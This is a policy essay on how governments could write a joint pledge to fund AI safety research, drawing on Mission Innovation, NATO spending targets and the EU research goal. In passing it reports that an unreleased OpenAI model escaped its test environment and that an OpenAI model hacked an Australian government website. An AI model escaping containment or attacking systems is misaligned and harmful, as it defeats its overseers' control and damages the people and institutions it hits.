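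Estimates based on money vary because people draw the boundary in different places. Britain's announcement of October 2026 is a good example. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, broke most of it down. (His report prints euros, but the dollar conversions show that the sums are in pounds.)

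| Item | Everything listed | With defences against misuse | Only work on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | £120m | £120m |
| Using AI to find and fix cyber weaknesses | £130m | £130m | |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | £100m | |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | £65m | £65m | |
| Sovereign AI Fund, including robotics and British start-ups | £120m | | |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | | |
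| Total | £558m | £415m | £120m |

The middle column follows Bengio and colleagues, who include tools for detecting and defending against biological threats and cyberattacks that use AI. The last column counts only research on the AI systems themselves, including their evaluation. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first gives a total more than three times the second. Whether to count biosecurity as AI safety is a question similar to whether to count coal research as clean energy.

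OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Counting these credits as cash would bring the total to about £760 million. That could overstate what the companies gave up, because £200 million is the maximum and the credits may cost less to supply than their price.

Companies have recently described their efforts in staff and computing power, which are even harder to add up. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the company's models to teams working on compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following. This is a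 real sacrifice for Anthropic, but to say how much safety research has grown, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on safety before and how many of the new arrivals will do research.

OpenAI made a similar shift in August 2026, when it paused some training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of computing power (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take a sixth of its computing power (20 ÷ 120).

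A company that counted monitoring as safety research could thus come close to a 20 percent target without doing any research. Monitoring may prevent more harm in the short term than a theoretical paper would, but it mostly protects the company's own systems, while published research can help every developer. For the same company in the same year, an estimate that includes monitoring will be far higher than one that doesn't.

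The promises also cover different periods. The £27 million for the Alignment Project is a total for grants that may run for several years, the Australian money from 2024 is a yearly sum, and the £120 million for the AI Security Institute has no stated period. Adding the three together therefore does not give the funding for any actual year. The same money can also be counted twice, once when a company or philanthropy reports giving it and again when the institute reports awarding it.

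### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some critics say that much of what companies call safety research mainly improves their products. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. On this view, money for "safety" can speed up the AI race that safety research is meant to make less dangerous.

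The Alignment Project's grants show how hard it is to separate safety research from research that improves AI performance. One grant funds work at Stanford on the mathematics of training, which aims to make it easier to predict what a model will learn and to steer it towards safer results. The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance", in the institute's words, which any AI company would want for commercial reasons. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, which is building a system that assesses how reliable its information is. Such a system should be less likely to deceive people and would presumably give more accurate answers too.

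Excluding all research with a commercial benefit would be a mistake. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it also improves their models, and a method that makes a model useless won't protect anyone. Altman and Brockman seem to have meant something like this when they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" in their reply to Leike. The argument can be right even though it is convenient for a company that wants to count product development as safety.

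The critics have a stronger argument about additional spending. If a method makes a product more profitable, the company has a reason to pay for it whether or not it has promised anything, so counting that work towards a pledge would raise the total without changing what anyone does. Bengio and colleagues describe safety problems as ones that more computing power alone won't solve, which suggests a partial test. It would exclude simply training a larger model, but it would include a lot of ordinary product research, which also requires more than computing power.

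Company leaders can define safety research even more loosely. Tech Brew reported that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If a pledge accepted safety-adjacent projects, a company could count almost any work that made its models behave better, including work it was already doing to please its customers.

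## How to write a funding pledge for AI safety research

Governments that wanted to promise money for AI safety research together would have to agree on nine things: the verb, the unit, the definition, the baseline, the target, the end date, the reporting, the outside check and the consequence of failure. Mission Innovation's founders agreed on a weak verb, a target and a yearly report, and left most of the rest to each member. A stricter pledge might read:

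> In each budget from 2028 to 2030, every member government will ask its legislature for enough money to bring its spending on AI safety research to 0.002 percent of national income by 2030. All members will use the same definition of AI safety research. By the end of June each year, every member will publish a list of the grants it paid in the previous year. An outside auditor will decide which grants count and publish the reasons. A member that sends no list will lose its vote on joint projects, and the group will keep counting its last audited figure.

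The percentage is made up, because nobody has good enough figures to choose a real one. Each strict phrase would also give some government a reason not to sign.

### The verb

Mission Innovation's members promised only to "seek to double" their public clean-energy research funding, and President Obama met that wording as soon as he asked Congress for the first increase. Because Congress decides how much is spent, an American president can't honestly promise the spending itself but can promise to request it every year. Outsiders can check each request against a published budget within months. Such a promise would have made it clear whether Congress or the president was responsible for each year's American shortfall.

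Asking costs little if a leader expects the legislature to refuse, so members should also report what the legislature approved.

The strictest option is to let a government sign only after its finance ministry has approved the money, as the British finance ministry had for part of Britain's increase. Fewer countries could then sign on the day of a summit. The money would be more likely to arrive, but the pledge would be less likely to have caused the increase, unless other ministries used the coming signature to persuade the finance ministry to approve it.

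### Money, computing power or staff

A pledge is easiest to check when it is stated in money, because legislatures appropriate money and auditors already track it. But the same sum buys far less research when the work needs a lot of computer chips.

A government with a public supercomputer may prefer to pledge time on it. Its promise would have to be much more exact than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a government could deliver a million chip-hours on outdated hardware. A usable pledge would specify the type of chip, the hours per year and the maximum wait for researchers.

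Staff numbers are a suitable measure for an institute that tests models, where skilled people are the main constraint. But a ministry can easily raise the count by retitling existing employees, and a headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher.

Money is probably the best unit for the target. Members could count computing time at the price the government paid for it, and list computing credits from companies separately. A country with a large supercomputer and a small research budget might not join, because this rule would make its contribution look smaller than it would like.

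### The definition

Mission Innovation let each member define clean energy for itself, so its total included Chinese coal research and left out French nuclear research. NATO has compared its members' military budgets under a common definition since 1963 (NATO, 2026). That definition includes retired soldiers' pensions and research on equipment that is never built, but not civil defence. Every ally has to use it, which matters more than how narrow it is.

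When a project is partly civilian, NATO counts only the military part, and only if the government can identify or estimate its cost. Jan Pavel, an economist and former member of the Czech budget council, gave an example in Centrum.cz's *Česko vykázalo v obraně rekordní sumu na infrastrukturu. NATO většinu neuznalo* (2026). If a new road bridge would normally carry 40 tonnes but the army needs it to carry 60 tonnes for its tanks, the government can count only the extra cost of making it stronger.

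AI safety needs a similar rule, because so much of the work also serves another purpose. If a university buys a $50 million computing cluster and safety researchers use a tenth of it, the government should count $5 million toward its pledge. A grant to make a model more reliable is harder to divide, because the developer might have paid for that work anyway. One workable test would be to count such a grant only if the recipient has to share the method with other developers.

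Britain's package of October 2026 was worth £120 million or £415 million, depending on whether defences against AI-assisted hackers and biological attacks counted. A pledge could deal with this by separating core research on AI systems themselves from a wider group of defences, and setting a target only for the core. NATO did something similar in 2025, when its members promised to spend 3.5 percent of national income on core defence and up to 1.5 percent on related things such as protecting networks. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, notes that the official figures leave out the 1.5 percent. Each government can therefore claim what it likes about its spending in the wider category, which is a good reason to publish figures for both.

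A narrow core would deter governments whose AI security programmes are mostly about hacking or disease, because they would have to join with a very low figure or spend new money on a field where they have few experts.

### The baseline

Every member should set its baseline by counting all spending that fits the common definition, averaged over three years that ended before the talks began. Japan counted only part of its spending, so it could double its baseline by raising its total spending by about a sixth. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusual grant, and using past years prevents a ministry from delaying grants to lower its baseline. If a member later widens what it counts, as France did, it should recalculate its baseline to match.

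Members should also publish their baselines before they sign. Mission Innovation's members released theirs six months after Paris, when it was too late for anyone to object. This would delay the pledge, because somebody would have to go through several years of grants in each country and decide which were safety research. Leaders who wanted something to announce at the next summit might lose interest.

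### Who pays under each kind of target

Suppose five governments spend $60 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million a year on AI safety research, and want to raise their total from $100 million to $200 million. Each could double its budget, raise it to 0.002 percent of national income, or add $20 million. The national incomes in the table are invented.

| Government | National income | Spends now | Extra if it doubles | Extra to reach 0.002% of income | Extra if each adds the same sum |
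|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000bn | $60m | $60m | $20m | $20m |
| B | $1,000bn | $20m | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| C | $3,000bn | $10m | $10m | $50m | $20m |
| D | $1,500bn | $5m | $5m | $25m | $20m |
| E | $500bn | $5m | $5m | $5m | $20m |
| Total | $10,000bn | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m |

Doubling requires the largest increase from A, which already spends the most, and only $10 million from C, although C's economy is three-quarters the size of A's. It also makes the group depend on A's legislature, whose refusal would eliminate 60 percent of the planned increase. Mission Innovation depended on the US Congress in roughly the same way.

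If the target is a share of national income, C provides half of the increase. This is fairer, but C would have to multiply its budget by six, so it is the country most likely to withdraw. B has already reached the target and could cut its spending if its economy shrank, so the pledge would need to include a promise not to cut spending below its present level.

Equal sums are the easiest to check but the hardest on small countries. E would have to spend five times as much as before, and its extra $20 million would be eight times as large a share of national income as A's. The group could avoid this by dividing a fixed total in proportion to national income, with A paying $40 million of the $100 million and E paying $5 million. A fixed sum also loses value as prices rise, while a share of income grows with the economy.

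ITIF's gentler rule, under which research spending grows twice as fast as the economy, would be far too slow here. If its economy grew by 2 percent a year, C would need more than 90 years to reach 0.002 percent.

### What NATO and the European Union achieved

NATO and the European Union both set spending targets as a share of national income, and have had roughly 20 years or more to reach them.

| | NATO | European Union |
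|---|---|---|
| Target | 2% of national income on defence | 3% of national income on research |
| First agreed | 2006, by defence ministers | 2002, by heads of government |
| Whose money counts | National governments' | Governments' and companies' |
| Earlier result | 3 of 27 members reached it in 2014 | 1.81% in 2000 |
| Latest result | 28 of 31 reached it in 2025 | 2.24% in 2024 |

NATO's guideline had very little effect in its first eight years. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government adopted it themselves. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that European members and Canada then raised their spending by 33 percent after inflation in the eight years to 2022, and by 54 percent in the three years after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. The annual growth rate was about 3.6 percent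 in the first period and 15.5 percent in the second, which is slightly more than is needed to double spending in five years. The guideline stayed at 2 percent throughout, so the invasion explains the acceleration much better than the pledge does.

In 2025 NATO replaced the guideline with a much higher target of 3.5 percent plus 1.5 percent by 2035. ICDS reports that NATO's estimates for 2026 already put Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece above 3.5 percent. Four of the five border Russia or its ally Belarus.

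Governments might treat AI safety in the same way and raise budgets quickly only after something has gone badly wrong. Britain's latest increase, which came after an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website, is a small sign of this. A pledge would still have some use then, because ministers under pressure to act would already have a definition and a target.

The European Union has done worse. In 2002 its leaders agreed to raise research and development spending to 3 percent of GDP by 2010, with two-thirds of the money coming from the private sector, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Share of technological breakdown* (2025). The deadline is now 2030. ABC Color's *La UE, potencia científica, concentra su I+D privada en tecnología media* (2026) gives spending as 1.81 percent in 2000 and 2.24 percent in 2024. At that rate the EU would reach 3 percent in the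 2060s. Reaching it by 2030 would take an estimated €560 billion in additional investment, according to a European Commission report cited in The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* (2026).

Measuring the same record in money overstates the progress. EU research spending rose by 62 percent between 2014 and 2024, while its share of national income rose by only 0.1 percentage points (Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025) has both figures). Most of the increase in spending came from inflation and ordinary economic growth.

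The EU's governments could only partly deliver what they had promised. Their own research budgets came to 0.69 percent of national income in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency's summary of EU statistics. They would have to more than double those budgets to close the gap by themselves. The 3 percent target also doesn't bind any individual member, according to Mediafax's *Noua lege europeană a cercetării ar putea aduce schimbări*. Six of the 27 members have reached it, while Romania spent 0.46 percent in 2024 and has cut its government research budget per person since 2015.

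The European Parliament voted 399 to 78 for national targets in March 2026. In December the Commission proposed a research law that would make members write multi-year plans. On spending, the European Commission's *ERA ACT* refers only to "encouraging upward investment trajectories". EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a response from an alliance of research institutes, noted that the draft sets no binding national spending targets.

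A pledge on AI safety should therefore cover only money that the signing governments control, and give a figure for each government. Companies could make a separate pledge about their own budgets. If governments promised a combined public and private total, ministers and companies could blame each other for a shortfall.

### The end date

Five years is a long time in AI, though it seemed short in clean energy, where a power station can take that long to build. A five-year pledge signed in November 2021 would have run until November 2026 with a definition of AI safety research written a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

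A three-year pledge with yearly targets would be safer. Yearly targets stop a government from leaving the whole increase until the end, and they reveal a shortfall while the people who signed are probably still in office. NATO's new pledge runs for ten years, but unlike the 2014 version, it requires members to submit annual plans, and they will review the target in 2029.

The pledge period can't be very short, because governments budget slowly. The first full American budget that Obama could propose after the Paris meeting was for a year that began ten months later, and Congress had still not passed it when that year began. A two-year pledge might end before any new money reached a laboratory. Short deadlines also encourage spending on chips and larger grants to well-known groups rather than on training new researchers, which takes more than three years.

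### Reporting

Now suppose the five governments pledge to double their spending, but A keeps its budget flat and stops reporting. The other four keep their promise and raise their combined spending from $40 million to $80 million. If the group counts only "reporting members", it can announce that spending has risen by 100 percent. With A included, total spending has risen by 40 percent, from $100 million to $140 million.

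The mistake is easy to make because both percentages are correct. Mission Innovation did much the same when the United States stopped sending figures. A pledge can avoid this by keeping every member's baseline in the total and using the last known figure, clearly labelled, for any member that stops reporting. This can still overstate the rise. If A had halved its budget without reporting it, the true rise would be only 10 percent. But the group's results would no longer look better just because a poorly performing member stopped reporting.

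Members should also report what they have paid, and nobody should declare success based on estimates. NATO's first figures for 2025 put all 31 members with armed forces at 2 percent or more. Ten of them had reported between 2.00 and 2.05 percent, according to the German broadcaster DW, a suspiciously large number to be just above the target. The revised figures put three of those ten, Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, below 2 percent. Newstream's *Babiš* (2026) describes how a former Czech prime minister cited NATO's annual report to show that his government had reached 2.01 percent, although the report marked that number as an estimate.

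Waiting for final figures means a three-year pledge can't be judged until the fourth or fifth year. A small country may not have the staff to publish every grant, and some governments won't want rivals to know which laboratories they are paying.

### The outside check

NATO doesn't always accept the defence spending figures that governments report. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said that his country had reported spending 2.01 percent of GDP for 2025 and NATO had recognised 1.85 percent, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026). For 2026, the Czech figure was 2.06 percent and NATO's was 1.78 percent.

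Most of the difference for 2025 seems to have come from roads and railways. Centrum.cz found that infrastructure fell from 14.07 percent of Czech defence spending, or 23.6 billion koruna, in an earlier edition of NATO's tables to 5.74 percent in a later one. That was probably enough on its own to take the country below 2 percent. NATO's spokesman would not discuss the rejected projects and left the explanation to the Czech government, so some of the gap may be construction that was planned but never happened.

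Mission Innovation's pledge to double spending gave members a reason to declare too little at the start, because a lower baseline is easier to double. NATO's target is a share of national income, which involves no baseline, so its members have a reason to declare too much every year. An auditor of an AI safety pledge should therefore look hardest for spending left out of the baseline if members promised to double, and for ordinary computing projects labeled as safety research if they promised a share of income.

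The auditor should also give its reasons publicly, which NATO did not do. Czech politicians spent months accusing each other of lying about 0.15 percent of national income, and a published list of rejected projects might have settled the dispute.

Government AI safety institutes have the expertise to check how much each government spends on safety research, but they would receive much of the money, so they would have an interest in counting generously. National audit offices would be more independent, and outside scientists could advise them on what counts as safety research. Some governments would refuse to let foreigners check their spending, particularly on work connected with intelligence agencies. China and the United States seem the most likely to object, and a pledge without them would leave out the two countries with the most advanced AI companies.

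### The consequence of failure

NATO has no formal penalty for missing its spending guideline, but the United States, which protects the other members, regularly complains about those who fall short. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. According to CSIS, he also said that American "annual NATO dues" would be "contingent on other countries meeting their defense spending targets".

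Even this pressure doesn't always work. Babiš said the same month that his government would miss 2 percent again because "we have to put public finances in order first". Reuters' *Czech Republic will miss NATO defence spending target again this year* (2026) added that he had meanwhile raised spending on energy subsidies and roads. According to ČT24's *Česko loni nesplnilo závazek dávat na obranu dvě procenta* (2026), he had also told the Financial Times that he ought to have an advantage as a supporter of President Trump. Spain negotiated an exemption from the new target. When a penalty depends on one powerful member's mood, that member's friends can easily escape it, and it can't apply to the powerful member itself.

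Penalties under an AI pledge could range from publishing a list of governments that fell short to expelling them, which ITIF wanted Mission Innovation to do. The pledge could also offer benefits that make membership worth keeping. In a Cipher News column, a co-author of the *Nature Energy* study of eight major economies suggested a trade club for clean technology, with public research spending as one condition of membership. An AI group might offer access to shared test results or a say in how it awards joint grants. Members could also make their promises conditional, so that C's $50 million is due only if A has paid its $20 million. That protects C from being the only one to pay, but one missed payment could then cause the whole arrangement to collapse.

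A rough calculation shows the trade-off between strictness and membership. If all five governments signed a loose pledge to double their budgets and got the 27 percent rise that ITIF's totals show for Mission Innovation, they would spend an extra $27 million a year. If A instead refused to sign a strict pledge and left its budget unchanged, the other four would add $40 million by doubling theirs. The strict pledge would raise more than the loose one as long as those four delivered more than about two-thirds of the increase they promised.

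This favours strictness a little, but A brings more than money. If most of the leading AI developers are in A, its absence could also leave the group's researchers without access to the models they need to study.

### Where clean energy is a poor guide

Public spending on AI safety research is close to zero in many countries, which was not true of energy research in most of Mission Innovation's founding members. Australia's contribution to the 2024 research promise on AI-generated content was $1.42 million a year, so doubling it would add only another $1.42 million a year. A country that spends nothing could meet a doubling target by continuing to spend nothing. The target was too hard for Finland in 2015, but it would be too easy for most governments in AI safety. A pledge to spend a share of income or a minimum sum makes more sense.

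Private companies also matter more in AI than in clean energy. They pay for most AI research, own most of the best chips, and control the models. A university can buy a solar cell and take it apart, but it can examine the most advanced AI models that closely only if the company allows it. A government might therefore double its grants while researchers could still study only older or smaller systems. A pledge could address this by including a promise to negotiate access or require it by law, though a spending target wouldn't measure either.

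The *Nature Energy* study associated the growth of clean-energy budgets with rivalry as well as cooperation, since a country that invents a cheaper battery can sell it. In AI, rivalry gives governments a stronger reason to pay for more capable systems than for safer ones. A pledge on AI safety would therefore have less support from national self-interest than Mission Innovation had, and might achieve less even with identical wording. The exception is cyber defence, which governments have obvious reasons of their own to fund.

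Some safety research also has to stay secret. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer has fixed the problem, and intelligence agencies won't describe what they know about other countries' systems. An auditor with security clearance could confirm how much was spent without publishing the research. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the research was good, and a government could pass off a lot of unrelated work as secret safety research. Limiting secret projects to a fixed fraction of the spending that counts toward the pledge, perhaps a fifth, would reduce the temptation to do this.

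Results are also harder to measure in AI safety than in clean energy. Anyone can look up the price of solar power, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI system is. A model that passes every test may be safe, or the tests may be bad. Governments should therefore be cautious about spending pledges, because the money could produce little without anybody noticing. They might end up with one anyway, since spending is among the few things they can measure.

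### The case for doing something else

Critics could fairly question whether a pledge is worth making. The evidence that Mission Innovation raised spending is thin, the EU has missed its target for 16 years, and NATO members' military budgets rose sharply only after a war began. A pledge also lets leaders look active while giving up little. Oil producers could join Mission Innovation without pumping less oil, and governments that don't want to regulate their AI companies could sign a research pledge instead.

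Alternatively, governments could pay into a common fund, with a single office awarding the grants. Everyone can see whether a contribution has arrived, so baselines and relabelling matter much less. NATO has funds of this kind, worth about €4.6 billion in 2025. Members contribute by a formula based on national income, and the American share is about 14.9 percent. The total is well under 1 percent of what NATO's members spend on defence. Governments seem willing to pool only small sums, even when they spend large ones at home, because they lose control over who gets the money. A common fund for AI safety might therefore stay small even if it starts well.

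The other alternative is a law requiring developers to test their most capable models, let outside researchers examine them, and pay for the work. This would reach the private money and chips that a government pledge can't, and the government would need to fund only enforcement each year. If a government had enough political support for only one measure, this would probably achieve more than a promise to raise a small research budget.

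A duty to test AI models is only as useful as the tests. Companies can use existing methods, but each has little reason to pay for better ones that its competitors would get for free. Regulators also need experts who don't work for the companies they regulate. Public research supplies both better methods and independent experts. It also faces different opponents than regulation does, so a minister who can't get a safety law past the AI industry may still be able to get $20 million for research from the treasury.

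Oil producers signed Mission Innovation, but that doesn't prove governments used it to look active instead of doing something tougher. The same conference produced the Paris Agreement, and the research money may have helped countries reach it. Whether an AI pledge would help or delay regulation probably depends on when governments sign it. If they sign it as part of a negotiation over duties for developers, it could bring in countries that want help with the costs. If they sign it first and by itself, ministers could point to it for three years as a reason to wait.
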